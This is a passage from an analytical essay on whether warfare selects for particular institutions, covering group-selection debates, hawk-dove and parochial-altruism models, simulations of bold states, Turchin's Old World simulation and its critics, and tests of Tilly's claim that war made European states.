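Much of the controversy is about whether the group adds anything to the explanation. The biologist Stuart West and colleagues argue that group selection is another way of describing inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on relatives as well as its own offspring. Under W. D. Hamilton's rule, a costly act spreads if *r* × *b* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipients, and *r*, relatedness, is how much more likely than average the recipients are to share the helper's trait.

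The condition for group selection reduces to Hamilton's rule. Suppose contributing costs a member *c*, and each member gains *b* if everyone contributes. A contributor then falls behind shirkers in the same group by *c*, while each member gains a net *b* − *c* if everyone contributes. The condition becomes (*b* − *c*)/*c* > (1 − F_ST)/F_ST, which simplifies to F_ST × *b* > *c*. In large groups F_ST is approximately equal to *r*, so this is Hamilton's rule.

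The biologist David Sloan Wilson (2017), in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, accepts the equivalence but draws the opposite conclusion. If both methods account for the same causes, the success of inclusive fitness cannot show that group selection is absent. He seems right, but West and colleagues are also right that the new label adds no predictions. In either method, the result depends on whether people who share a norm mostly deal with one another.

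Tooby's more substantial objection is that many supposed cases of group selection involve no sacrifice. He imagines a lottery in which a one-dollar ticket returns one dollar on average and a four-dollar ticket returns sixteen. Four people who pool their money to buy the larger ticket get an average of four dollars each. Every member gains, so self-interest explains why they joined. Tooby expects such cases to be much more common than those in which individuals lose out within their group, and says nobody has established a clear example of a human genetic trait of the second kind.

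Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew replied to a related argument by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had written in 2012 that group selection was a false lead. They pointed out that genes within a body can also conflict, yet anatomists rightly ask how the shape of the pelvis helps a person walk. In the same way, one can ask what a termite mound's cooling system does for the colony. This reply supports describing groups as having functions, but it doesn't refute Tooby's point, because a function that benefits everybody needs no special explanation for why individuals perform it. Supporters of cultural group selection can accept this. Once a group punishes cowards, fighting may be in each man's interest, so competition between groups only has to explain why that rule spread and others did not.

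*Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a critical review, raises another objection, that conquest acts on groups, whereas individuals decide whether to copy a successful neighbour. The Price equation can count both if *W* includes the groups that adopt a culture as well as those that descend from it. But the covariance then depends on what people think is worth copying, so selection overlaps with deliberate choice.

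The philosopher Kim Sterelny questions whether culture has lineages at all. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* recounts his argument that people learn from many others and from their surroundings, so a norm often has no identifiable parent. Guglielmino and colleagues' comparison of 47 traits across 277 African societies partly supports him. Customs of family and kinship were mostly inherited from ancestral cultures, but house types and the division of work between the sexes also spread strongly between neighbouring societies. Selection on lineages is therefore more plausible for some institutions than for others.

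### Who benefits from the rules?

Pinker thinks manipulation explains much of what looks like sacrifice for a group, because leaders exploit people's evolved tendencies to help relatives and return favours. He says even the men who volunteered in the First World War were usually "victims of positive illusions" about a quick and fairly safe victory. Turchin, in *The ‘Big Mistake’ and ‘Grand Deception’ Hypotheses*, replies that the British kept volunteering long after the slaughter had become obvious, and that the government did not introduce conscription until 1916. Some leaders also risked their own lives. Rome's senators fought in the front lines against Hannibal, and at Cannae the Senate lost a larger proportion of its members than the citizenry did.

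Turchin also doubts that anyone could test the idea of a grand deception. Tim Tyler, a reader, replied that investigators can compare propaganda with the facts, and that patriotic beliefs may persist after the people who first profited from them are gone, with the elite eventually coming to believe them too. That seems fair. The Roman case is evidence against the simple view that cynical leaders deceived their followers, but it does not show that Rome's rivals lost because their elites were less willing to die.

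Coercion is a simpler explanation than deception. Manvir Singh, Luke Glowacki and Richard Wrangham proposed in 2016 that self-interested people create rules together and force them on others where they can. A king may impose military service because it protects his throne, which requires no selection among kingdoms. Handley and Mathew object that this proposal cannot easily explain the Kenyan norms, since herders would gain from banning raids on other peoples too.

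The objection is strongest when everyone in a group has the same interests, and in a raiding society they may not. Glowacki and Wrangham found that among the Nyangatom, herders who live near the Turkana, men who had been prolific raiders in their youth ended up with more wives and children. Raiders may therefore support a norm that is bad for most other people. Distinguishing this explanation from group selection requires knowing whether the norm follows the interests of the group's powerful members or whether groups with the norm expand at the expense of groups without it, though both could be true of the same norm.

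### Armies and companies under one command

The herders have no central government, and Handley and Mathew distinguish their informal norms from the formal rules that states and firms impose from above. A commander can order soldiers to fight and imprison those who refuse, and a company can pay people who contribute and dismiss those who don't. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* (Turchin and Gavrilets, 2009) explains why such control can extend over millions of people. Each person has to deal with only one superior and a limited number of subordinates, and the hierarchy can grow by adding levels. In six historical empires, the number of levels rose by about one for every tenfold increase in population.

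Williams's argument is much weaker when a group can command its members. In the example with groups at 52% and 48%, the overall share of contributors fell because each group lost 2 points internally. If discipline prevented that loss, the overall share would rise to 50.4%. An army's doctrine can affect whether it wins even if its soldiers aren't altruists and don't believe in the war. The dispute over whether evolution could have made people self-sacrificing therefore matters much less here. Pinker's claim about deceived volunteers also matters less, because an army of conscripts could spread its doctrine just as well by winning.

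However, the conflict between member and group shifts to the people who hold power or compete for it. Suppose that managers who put their own power first make up 52% of one company and 48% of another of equal size. They are good at winning promotion, so their share rises by 2 points in each company. They are also bad for business, so the company with more of them shrinks by 20% while the other grows by 20%. In the Price equation, the difference in growth lowers the overall share of such managers by 0.4 points (the covariance term), while promotion within companies raises it by 2 points. Their overall share therefore rises from 50% to 51.6%. Power-seeking can spread even though competition between companies works against it.

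The coercion argument is stronger for an army or company than for a clan. If a general adopts an aggressive doctrine to advance his career, or a chief executive expands a firm to earn more, the policy began as a deliberate decision. Selection could at most explain why it outlasts the person who chose it and spreads. Handley and Mathew regard a study of firms as the most direct support for cultural group selection. It found that more competition between firms led to more cooperation inside them. But managers and workers may have been responding to the threat of failure, in which case no uncooperative firm had to fail.

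Sterelny's objection also still applies, since a general staff can borrow from a dozen foreign armies and an official manual may not descend from any single predecessor. Even highly disciplined groups must differ for selection to act between them. If two armies have identical doctrines, selection between them cannot favour one doctrine over another, however fiercely they fight. Rival organisations that hand their decisions to the same AI model could end up in that position.

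## Do models of conflict favour the aggressive?

When rival groups follow different doctrines, each one's success depends on which others it meets, so aggression may stop spreading before it takes over. Biologists found a simple way to work out where it levels off.

### Hawks and doves

In many snake species, males wrestle each other without using their fangs, and a mule deer will not attack a rival that has exposed its unprotected side. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked how such restraint could benefit the individual animal and not only its species. They introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, a way of behaving that no rare alternative can beat once most of the population has adopted it.

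The simplest model of this kind, which came after their article, has only two strategies. As the London Review of Books article *Evolution and Theory of Games* describes them, a hawk fights dangerously, while a dove fights only in ritual form and retreats from a hawk. Suppose two animals compete for a prize worth *V*, and the loser of a real fight suffers an injury that costs *C*, which is more than *V*. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning or getting hurt, so they average (*V* − *C*)/2. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, which gets nothing. Two doves settle the matter harmlessly and average *V*/2. If a share *p* of the population are hawks and animals meet at random, then:

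hawk's average payoff = *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*

dove's average payoff = (1 − *p*)*V*/2

A hawk's expected payoff exceeds a dove's by (*V* − *pC*)/2. Hawks therefore do better than doves when hawks are rare and worse when they are common, and the mix settles where the difference is zero, at *p* = *V*/*C*.

With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 10, 40% of the population are hawks. Everyone then averages 1.2, whereas an all-dove population would average 2. Nobody prefers this outcome, but an all-dove population cannot last, because the first hawk to appear in it would get 4.

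Making injuries less severe leaves the population worse off. If the loss from an injury falls to 5, the share of hawks rises to 80% and the average payoff drops to 0.4. Each fight does half as much damage, but fights between two hawks now make up 64% of meetings instead of 16%, so the total damage doubles. The trend reverses only when the loss from an injury is smaller than the prize. Everyone is then a hawk, and reducing the loss further makes the fights less harmful without making them more common.

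These figures are illustrative and don't describe any real army, but they may help explain why the effect of automation is hard to predict. If drones replace soldiers and a government loses less in a defeat, *C* falls and aggression spreads. If automated war is more ruinous for the loser, *C* rises. With *C* at 40, only 10% would be hawks and the average payoff would recover to 1.8. *C* also covers only the losses that affect which organisations survive or attract imitators, and a war can devastate a population while doing very little harm to the institution that started it.

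### Hitting back

Maynard Smith and Price's own, more detailed model was a computer simulation of fights between five strategies. At each move, an animal could use harmless tactics, use dangerous ones or retreat. It earned 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury, and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Hawks, which always used dangerous tactics, averaged −19.5 points against one another. "Mice", which fled at the first sign of danger, averaged 19.5 against hawks, so a population of hawks was not stable.

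The stable strategy was "Retaliator", which fought harmlessly unless its opponent turned dangerous and then fought back. In a population of Retaliators, a Retaliator averaged a payoff of 29 and a Hawk −18.1. Mice also averaged 29 because no animal attacked them, so their numbers could grow by chance. But once Mice exceeded 7% of the population, too few animals retaliated to keep the others restrained, and the most successful strategy was one that occasionally attacked to test its opponents and kept attacking if they didn't fight back.

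Deadlier weapons could destroy this stability. When a single dangerous move has a 90% chance of causing serious injury, hawks become stable, because victims rarely get to hit back. In the simpler game, by contrast, making injury more harmful always reduces the share of hawks. A weapon discourages attack if using it would ruin both sides, but it rewards striking first if it disables the victim before they can respond. Automated forces that can launch within seconds might have either effect, depending on whether the other side's forces would survive to respond.

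Hawk also became the best strategy when retreating unharmed carried as large a penalty as a serious injury. Most animals that back down will get another chance to mate. A state that expects its enemy to destroy it after a retreat has no such reason to give way.

Maynard Smith and Price also considered contests in which nobody can get seriously hurt and the side that holds out longer wins. No fixed limit on how long to persist is stable, because an opponent that persists slightly longer always beats it. The stable strategy is to choose a limit at random, with an average equal to the value of the prize, *V*. Both sides use up resources until one gives up, and each loses *V*/2 on average. Since each wins *V* half the time, their average gain is zero. If two states could fight entirely with machines and risk no lives, they might still waste resources worth as much, between them, as the prize.

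### Loyalty at home, hostility abroad

In these games each animal fights for itself. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) models people who fight for their group. Each person is either altruistic, making sacrifices to help the group, or not. Each is also either parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant. Only parochial altruists fight. They do worst within their own group, because they make these sacrifices, risk death and miss the benefits of peaceful dealings with outsiders.

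The simulation had 20 groups of 26 people, a quarter of whom moved to another group each generation. The groups met in pairs. A meeting was more likely to turn hostile if either group had many parochial members, and a hostile meeting was more likely to become a war if one group had a much larger share of fighters. War killed 14% of the fighters on both sides. The losing side also lost civilians, and it lost more of them when the two groups were more unequal. The winners' children then filled the vacant places.

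The population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, only 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike one, two thirds were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings were hostile. The same costs and benefits sustained both conditions, so whether aggression prevailed depended instead on where the population started and on chance events. Those events could tip the population from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

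War was most frequent when between 40% and 70% of people were parochial altruists. Above 70%, groups were usually too evenly matched to fight. Wars may therefore become rarer as aggression becomes nearly universal, so counting them is a poor way to track its spread.

Lehmann and Feldman (2008), in *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery*, used equations to separate two traits that Choi and Bowles had studied by simulation. Belligerence makes a man's group more likely to attack, and bravery makes it more likely to win. Both are costly to the man himself. When groups are large and attacks are rare, their condition for belligerence to spread simplifies to

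cost / benefit < 2*ux*(1 − *m*) / (*N*[1 − (1 − *m*)²])

The cost is the number of offspring a man loses by being belligerent, and the benefit is the rise in his group's chance of attacking. *N* is the number of men in a group, *m* the share of people who migrate each generation, *u* the attacker's chance of winning, and *x* the share of places in a conquered group that the winners take over. With 50 men, 10% migration, and *u* and *x* both at one half, the right-hand side is 0.047. Raising migration to 25% cuts it to 0.017, because migration makes groups more alike. For the same benefit, belligerence can then spread only if men lose far fewer offspring by it.

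For bravery, the number 2 replaces *u* in the formula. Since *u* cannot exceed 1, selection for bravery is at least twice as strong as selection for belligerence. Bravery is favoured more because it helps a group both when it attacks and when it defends itself, whereas belligerence only leads to attacks. In Schmookler's parable, threatened tribes have to match an aggressor's strength. If Lehmann and Feldman are right, war in the parable would spread the ability to fight more readily than the desire to start fights.

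They add that if people learned these traits instead of inheriting them, the traits could spread in groups of any size. Lehmann (2011), in *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery*, extended the model to cases in which the victors grow by using the resources they capture instead of settling the losers' land. But in an interview for *Tribal war drove human evolution of aggression* (2008), he said that he did not think the earlier study helped "in one way or another to understand war between states".

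### Who decides, and who gains?

Lehmann and Feldman assumed that fathers control whether their sons fight. A father loses less genetically from a son's death than the son does, so selection for bravery could be half as strong if sons decided for themselves. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* argues more generally that researchers studying the evolution of war have paid little attention to who decides whether to fight and how the interests of those involved differ. These differences also matter for states, because leaders seldom fight in the wars they start.

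*A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* (Pandit, Pradhan and van Schaik, 2017) describes wars that each man decides whether to join according to what he expects to gain. Egalitarian groups tended to beat despotic groups, even stronger ones, because many men on the despotic side had little to defend. The model sets the cost of war at zero, so it overstates how often wars happen. It also assumes there are no professional armies. A ruler who could fight with machines would not need volunteers, so equality within a group might no longer give it this advantage.

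Evidence is mixed on whether war produces people who are both loyal and hostile. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, measured the two traits separately by asking people to divide money. Among 193 fans of two rival German football clubs, generosity towards fellow fans and bias against the other club each helped predict who would pay to harm the other side. This fits the assumption that both traits contribute to conflict.

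Choi and Bowles's model also predicts that both traits should rise with conflict, but two studies each found that only one trait was higher where there was more conflict. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, people near a violent border were more generous to their own group than people living inland, but no more biased against a hostile neighbour. When 236 Americans made choices involving pairs of groups such as Republicans and Democrats, they were slightly more biased where they saw more conflict, but no more generous to their own side. Their bias also varied from one opposing group to another, which the original model does not allow. Neither study could randomly assign people to a conflict, so other differences may explain the results. Böhm and colleagues say that most scholars now find the genetic version implausible, though a version in which people learn these attitudes remains possible.

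### Why bold states might win

*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) models states directly, on a grid of 900 provinces initially divided among 50 states. Each state collects resources from its provinces and attacks the neighbour it is most likely to beat, if it thinks its chance is above 50%. It sees its neighbours' strength accurately but multiplies its own by a fixed "confidence factor", so a state with a factor of 4 will attack a neighbour three times as strong as itself. Real strength determines each side's chance of winning, and the winner takes a province. If a state breaks up, the new states inherit its confidence factor, so the model has the heredity that selection requires.

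Overconfident states usually took over, even though all the extra wars they started were against stronger opponents. Johnson and colleagues varied the size of the map, the number of states and other settings. In every combination the typical survivor was overconfident, by an average factor of about 1.6, but extreme overconfidence was not an advantage.

Johnson and colleagues found several reasons why bold states can come out ahead. Bold states fight more often, so although many perish, a few win several wars in a row and grow too large to stop. Johnson and colleagues compare this to buying more lottery tickets. Bold states are also more likely to attack a weak neighbour at the same time as another state, which forces the victim to split its defences. Finally, if states demand better than even odds before they attack, those that judge their strength accurately pass up wars they would probably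 win. If states will attack at worse than even odds, underconfident states have the advantage.

The lottery effect means that a type of state can succeed even when most states of that type are destroyed. A government that looked only at the surviving empires might conclude that boldness was wise, even if a bold state at the start of the simulation would probably be destroyed.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish overconfidence from a taste for risk, because an overconfident state attacks only when it believes it will win. But in their model the distinction does not affect behaviour. A state that judged its strength correctly but was willing to attack anyone less than four times as strong as itself would make the same choices as one with a confidence factor of 4. Software that estimated a state's chances accurately would therefore make it cautious only if the state also refused to fight at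 poor odds.

The advantage of boldness disappears when war causes heavy losses. When Johnson and colleagues made each side suffer losses in proportion to the resources its opponent committed, the survivors' confidence fell as those losses rose. They do not claim that overconfidence is an advantage today. Since 1500, states that started wars have lost between a quarter and a half of them, and since 1945 they have lost more than half.

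### Predators and alliances

In most runs of that model, only one state remained at the end. Earlier simulations had raised the same possibility. In Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka's 1977 simulation, states on a map of hexagons fought and formed coalitions, and conquest often led to a single empire. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll built on this work in 1990 to compare rules states might use to decide when to fight and whom to support. Cederman, in *Emergent Actors in World Politics*, let states form and disappear. He found that competition makes states alike, as Waltz predicted, only when the struggle for power is fierce, and that such a struggle can end with one dominant state instead of a balance.

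Predators do best in these models when each victory gives them the means for the next attack and their victims face them one at a time. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out defensive alliances, and accept that including them could protect weak states and reduce the advantage of boldness. They defend the omission by pointing out that two predators can gang up on a victim without any agreement, just by choosing the same target, while defenders have to coordinate, trust one another and stop members from leaving the fighting to the rest.

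The hawk-dove game can show how reliable a defensive alliance needs to be. Suppose that whenever a hawk robs a dove of a prize *V*, there is a chance *q* that other doves combine to inflict an injury *C* on the hawk, although it keeps the prize. A rare hawk then averages *V* − *qC*, while the doves around it average *V*/2, so hawks cannot spread if *q* is greater than *V*/(2*C*). If the prize is worth 4 and an injury subtracts 10, the doves need to respond more than one time in five. If an injury subtracts only 5, they need to respond more than two times in five. The less an injury harms the hawk, the more reliably the doves must respond. The calculation leaves out any losses the doves suffer by responding.

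Weak states can also survive by paying a stronger one for protection. *Trilateral politics in hierarchy war and state formation* simulates this with three actors, so a state can turn to one neighbour for protection against another. In the simulation, states were at least 2.5 times as likely to unite because of the danger of war as for economic gain. Where people were more willing to pay for shared services, buffer states formed more easily and prevented some wars. A model with only two sides would miss these arrangements. But the weaker state can lose some or all of its independence in exchange for protection, so peace may come with fewer independent states rather than a balance among many.

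### The evolutionary case for offensive realism

According to John Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism, great powers seek as much power as they can get because no government stands above them and they can't be sure of one another's intentions. Dominic Johnson, who led the work on overconfidence, and Bradley Thayer argued in *The Evolution of Offensive Realism* (2016) that the theory also has a basis in human nature. In their view, early humans lived in small groups with no authority to protect them, so natural selection favoured self-interest, a drive for dominance and favouritism towards one's own group, and leaders still have these dispositions.

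Research on judgement gives them some support. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's conclusion that all the biases he and his colleagues had uncovered in 40 years favour hawkish decisions. If that is right, people may start wars that they would have rejected after careful calculation.

The models give the argument weaker support. Aggression does not always win without a government. In Maynard Smith and Price's model, which has none, most of the animals ended up fighting only in self-defence. The people in Choi and Bowles's model could end up either peaceful or warlike. Even where selection favours hostility towards outsiders, this does not show that seeking as much power as possible is still an advantage, and Johnson's own model suggests that it stops being one once war causes large enough losses.

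Johnson and Thayer's argument also concerns past selection among people, whose descendants now make deliberate choices. It does not require aggressive states to outlast others today. It also would not apply directly to an army whose decisions came from software, because software does not inherit human instincts. Language models that learn from human writing may still pick up some of the same habits, and researchers have used war games to try to find out whether they do.

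### What decides the outcome

The models disagree about who wins mainly because they make different assumptions about a few conditions. Better information, for example, can favour either caution or recklessness. It lets a weak state avoid a war it would lose, but Maynard Smith and Price observed that if animals can recognise a reckless opponent and keep away from it, visible recklessness becomes an advantage. A male elephant in musth, a periodic state of frenzy, secretes a dark fluid down its face that no calmer elephant can fake, and others avoid it. A state that visibly handed its launch decisions to a machine might gain in the same way, until its rivals did so too.

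| Condition | Aggression does better when | Aggression does worse when |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of fighting | The attacker loses little, or others bear the loss | Fighting is expensive for the side that starts it |
| First strike | It disables the victim | The victim can still retaliate |
| Spoils of conquest | Winners can use what they take to fight again | Conquest yields little |
| Retreat | Backing down is as bad as defeat | A state that backs down can recover |
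| Information | Others recognise recklessness and give way | States can tell which wars they would lose, and avoid them |
| Coalitions | Attackers converge on the same weak state | Defenders respond reliably to any attack |
| Movement between groups | Groups stay distinct | People and their habits move freely |

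## Does history show war selecting institutions?

Models of conflict show what war could favour, but finding out what it did favour requires records of many societies over a long period, including those that failed. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) simulated the growth of states across Africa, Europe and Asia and compared the results with maps of the large states that existed there between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE.

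### A simulated Old World

The simulation divides the land into squares 100 kilometres wide, and every square with agriculture starts as an independent community. Each community has or lacks certain "ultrasocial" norms and institutions, such as professional bureaucracy, formal education or trust towards other ethnic groups. These help hold a large society together but disadvantage the smaller groups inside it. For example, an ethnic group that cooperates only with its own members can easily exploit one that trusts everybody. Communities in the model are therefore much more likely to lose these traits than to gain them. If losing a trait were 50 times as likely as gaining it, and nothing else happened, only about 2% of communities would have it in the long run.

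War pushes the other way. Each year, every square on a border gets one chance to attack in a random direction. A state's power is

power = 1 + *β* × *U* × *S*

where *S* is the number of squares it holds, *U* is the average number of ultrasocial traits per square, and *β* sets how much the traits matter. Defenders on high ground get extra power. An attack succeeds with probability

(attacker's power − defender's power) / (attacker's power + defender's power)

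and always fails if the attacker is weaker. Suppose two lowland states have ten squares each, *β* is 1, and the attacker averages four traits per square while the defender averages two. Their powers are 41 and 21, so the attack succeeds 32% of the time, and an attack in the other direction never does. The winner annexes one square. States can also fall apart, and the risk rises with their size and falls with their ultrasocial traits.

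When a state annexes a square, its institutions spread there only if the conquered community takes on the victor's traits, whether because the victor converts the people, replaces their elite, or kills or expels them. This becomes more likely as the attacker's military technology improves. In this model, chariots and cavalry therefore strengthen heredity by making the losers more likely to end up with the winners' institutions, but they don't help a state win battles. The technology starts in squares next to the Eurasian steppe, where nomads rode horses, and spreads from one square to the next regardless of who wins the wars.

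For the comparison, Turchin and colleagues mapped every state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres at hundred-year intervals. They counted how often each of 2,647 farming squares lay inside such a state during each of three millennia, which gave 7,941 data points. In the simulation, as in history, large states appeared first in Mesopotamia, Egypt and northern China. They appeared later in western Europe, northern India and southern China, and later still in Japan and sub-Saharan Africa.

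The researchers also switched off parts of the model to see how much of the variance (the differences between squares) it could still explain:

| Version of the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Full model | 65% |
| Mountains have no effect | 48% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 17% |
| Military technology has no effect on the spread of institutions | 16% |

### What a good fit proves

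The drop from 65% to 16% shows that the model depends heavily on technology spreading from the steppe. Without it, costly norms, conquest and collapse could not reproduce the map. But anything else that spread from the edge of the steppe at a similar pace might produce much the same map. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe…* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020), a statistical follow-up, does not rule this out, because distance from the steppe could reflect trade or migration as well as cavalry.

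The maps also show what territory societies held, but not what institutions they had. Trust and bureaucracy are variables only in the simulation, so its fit to the maps cannot show directly that the societies that expanded had more of them. The 7,941 data points are not independent either, because neighbouring squares often belonged to the same empire.

The computational social scientist Russell Thomas criticised the study in a letter to the journal that published it. In *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?*, Thomas (2014) explains that his main objection was to the labels. An "ultrasocial trait" in the program could be any asset that makes a region powerful, and "warfare" could be migration or peaceful annexation. He wanted the researchers to test a rival model without war, in which complex society spread from the early river civilisations along trade routes.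 He also cited evidence that chariots in the Near East first spread as elite prestige objects and only later became important in war.

Turchin replied in *How Do You Fit an Elephant?* that an ultrasocial trait is unlike an ordinary asset, because a good climate benefits everyone who has it, whereas trust exposes people to groups that exploit it. He added that the team had tuned only four parameters to improve the fit, and challenged Thomas to build a model that did better. Turchin seems right about the traits, because communities in his model lose them easily and no region loses a good climate that way. But Thomas is right that switching off parts of a model does not test it against a different theory.

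*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) offers such a theory. In this simulation, farmers support a class of warriors, and a state annexes a region when it can send 20% more warriors there than the current holder can. Supplying them gets harder with distance, so expansion eventually stops. The warrior class keeps growing until its members fight over the spoils and the state splits in two. Each half has its own centre and can reach land that was too far from the old one, so civil war helps states spread.

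An earlier version of Bennett's model explained 60% of the variance in where large states were located, almost as much as the 2013 simulation, even though it contained no ultrasocial traits and all its states were equally competent. Two models can therefore fit the locations of large states about equally well when only one includes selection for cooperative institutions.

Bennett also faulted the 2013 simulation for starting military pressure along the whole steppe at once in 1500 BCE, producing thousands of tiny, short-lived states that do not appear in the historical record, and missing the sharp growth of the largest states after 600 BCE. He explains that growth in a newer version, in which nomads north of the Black and Caspian Seas invent horse cavalry in about 1000 BCE. As cavalry spreads, the farming states under threat improve their own armies and can then hold more land. A state can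 reorganise its army in response to nomad raids without any rival having to fall.

### Where weapons came from and what they changed

If war selects for good government, we might expect well-governed states to have the best weapons. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues tested this in *Rise of the war machines* (2021) using Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence. They recorded whether each of 373 societies used each of 46 military technologies, including metals, projectiles, armour, animals and fortifications. The societies came from 35 parts of the world and spanned almost 10,000 years.

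The size of the world's population, closeness to the Silk Road trade routes, ironworking and horse riding predicted improvement. A state's own population, territory and quality of administration played no major role. The researchers had expected world population to matter because more people means more potential inventors, wherever they live. The importance of trade routes suggests that societies often copied new weapons from one another.

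In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) then tested 17 possible causes of societies becoming larger and more complex, in more than 100,000 combinations. The best-supported combination was rising agricultural productivity together with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE. The 2021 result is some evidence against the reverse explanation, that big, well-run states simply acquired more weapons, because neither size nor good administration did much to predict a society's weapons.

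A more serious problem is that the 2022 study measured war only indirectly. Complexity Science Hub's *Blossoms through time* explains that the study used military technology as a proxy for the intensity of conflict, but a society can keep cavalry through a long peace or buy it for show. *Blossoms through time* also describes the technology as a sign of "cooperative investment" in defence, so the study's measure of the cause may already include some of the effect.

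Both studies also depend on Seshat. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviewed 127 works in cliodynamics, the mathematical study of history that Turchin founded. It found that 30% engaged with Seshat and 35% had Turchin as an author. It also recounts the retraction of an earlier Seshat study, published in *Nature* in 2019. That study had concluded that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods, but most of the relevant data were missing, and the researchers had counted the gaps as evidence that no such belief existed. When critics used only the observed data, the result reversed. The same mistake is less likely with weapons, because iron and horse gear leave clearer traces than beliefs, but an independent databank would be a better safeguard.

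### Did war make the states of Europe?

European records allow a closer test because they show which states fought and who gained land. The American sociologist Charles Tilly summed up his theory as "War made the state, and the state made war." In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, he compared state-building to a protection racket. As wars became more expensive, rulers had to extract more from their subjects, and gradually replaced local lords with their own officials. States that did this well could conquer others, while those that lost wars shrank or disappeared. Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918.

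The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt accepts that war mattered but thinks Tilly's theory is too Darwinian, because threatened states often survived by bargaining or finding allies. In *War, Trade, and State Formation*, Spruyt also asks how states with fixed borders displaced other kinds of authority, including empires that claimed to rule everyone. Gorski and Sharma, two other critics, say that inheritance did more than conquest to merge states. Passing a kingdom whole to the eldest son kept it from being divided among heirs, and marriages between ruling families could join kingdoms.

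Scott Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016) challenged the theory with data on all European states from 1100 to 1790. The typical state remained small throughout, and small states were more likely to survive than large ones. Abramson argues that this was because rulers could hire soldiers before mass conscription. In the fifteenth century Venice had 60% more revenue than France, so it could afford a strong army despite its size. He used chance variations in climate, which helped some areas feed large populations, and found that the growth of towns led to small, independent states, whereas large territorial states formed where towns were weak.

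The political scientist J. C. Sharman doubts that armies reliably learn what works. He argued in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that wars are too rare, and their outcomes have too many causes, for commanders to tell which of their practices brought victory. He also argued that too few states died, and conditions were too unstable, for effective practices to spread through the elimination of states that lacked them. If he is right, armies may copy a famous victor's methods without copying what made it win.

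Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) defended Tilly in *War Did Make States* by matching Abramson's borders with records of 346 wars between states. The number of states fell only from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790, but they argue that a simple count gives tiny states too much weight. They squared each state's share of Europe's land and added the results, which gives the chance that two randomly chosen places belong to the same state. That chance rose from 0.09 to 0.23.

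The two measures can differ widely. If one state holds half the land and 50 others hold 1% each, the chance is 0.5² + 50 × 0.01², or about 0.26. If all 51 were the same size, it would be about 0.02. So Abramson can be right that the typical state stayed small, and Cederman and colleagues can also be right that a few large states came to hold much more of the land.

A territorial gain counted as warlike only if the states gaining and losing the land had fought on opposite sides during or just before the transfer. Prussia and Russia grew mainly by war, while France gained slightly more land peacefully than by war. The Habsburgs acquired much of their early territory through marriage, but later took large areas from the Ottoman Empire by force. Overall, larger states gained more land than smaller ones, and their advantage was much greater in wartime.

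The evidence that conquest led to more conquest is less secure. States that had already gained land in war tended to gain more in later wars, but this effect became too small to distinguish from zero when the researchers compared each state only with its own past. Small states did not lose more land in war than large ones, so the results on losses fit Tilly's theory less well. Cederman and colleagues see little support for a drastic "Darwinian" process driven only by conquest.

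A state could also acquire land without spreading its institutions. Cederman and colleagues observe that even French kings ruled mostly through local elites until the Revolution. Abramson notes that many states of the period were composites, whose parts kept their own parliaments and officials. In terms of the 2013 simulation, the victor annexed the square, but the community often kept its old traits.

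### Safer societies or crueller ones?

If war did favour larger and stronger states, it may have made life inside them safer, as the historian Ian Morris argues in *The Evolution of War* (2012). In his account, hunter-gatherers who lost a fight could usually move away, but as farming spread and the land filled up, losers increasingly had nowhere to go. The winners absorbed them into larger societies and suppressed fighting among their subjects, largely to fight other societies more effectively. By his figures, violence commonly killed 10–20% of people in Stone Age societies, but only 1–2% of the world's population in the twentieth century, despite its world wars and genocides.

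Morris says that the wars that built large societies tended to be crueller than prehistoric ones, and that the benefits took thousands of years to appear. Between about 200 and 1400 CE, wars across much of Eurasia both built and broke up large societies, with no lasting gain. He also warns that another great war could now destroy humanity.

Part of his evidence that war was the cause is the order of events. Southwest Asia was first to domesticate plants and animals and first to have cities and governments, and East Asia followed in both. States generally arose three to four thousand years after domestication. But the order would look much the same if farming itself had produced large societies. The death rates are disputed too. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, reviews criticism of Steven Pinker's similar figures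 and cites a study by Falk and Hildebolt, which found that war deaths depend on a society's population, whatever its form of government. Falk and Hildebolt concluded that people in small societies are not inherently more violent.

A society that is safe for its own members may still be merciless towards its enemies. Basava used ethnographic and historical sources to record how likely each of 73 societies was to kill different kinds of people on the enemy side. Larger and more centralised societies should have killed more indiscriminately if selection for strength also favoured cruelty, and less indiscriminately if government brought restraint. Basava found little or no evidence for either pattern, and no strong link between indiscriminate killing and formal armies or territorial expansion.

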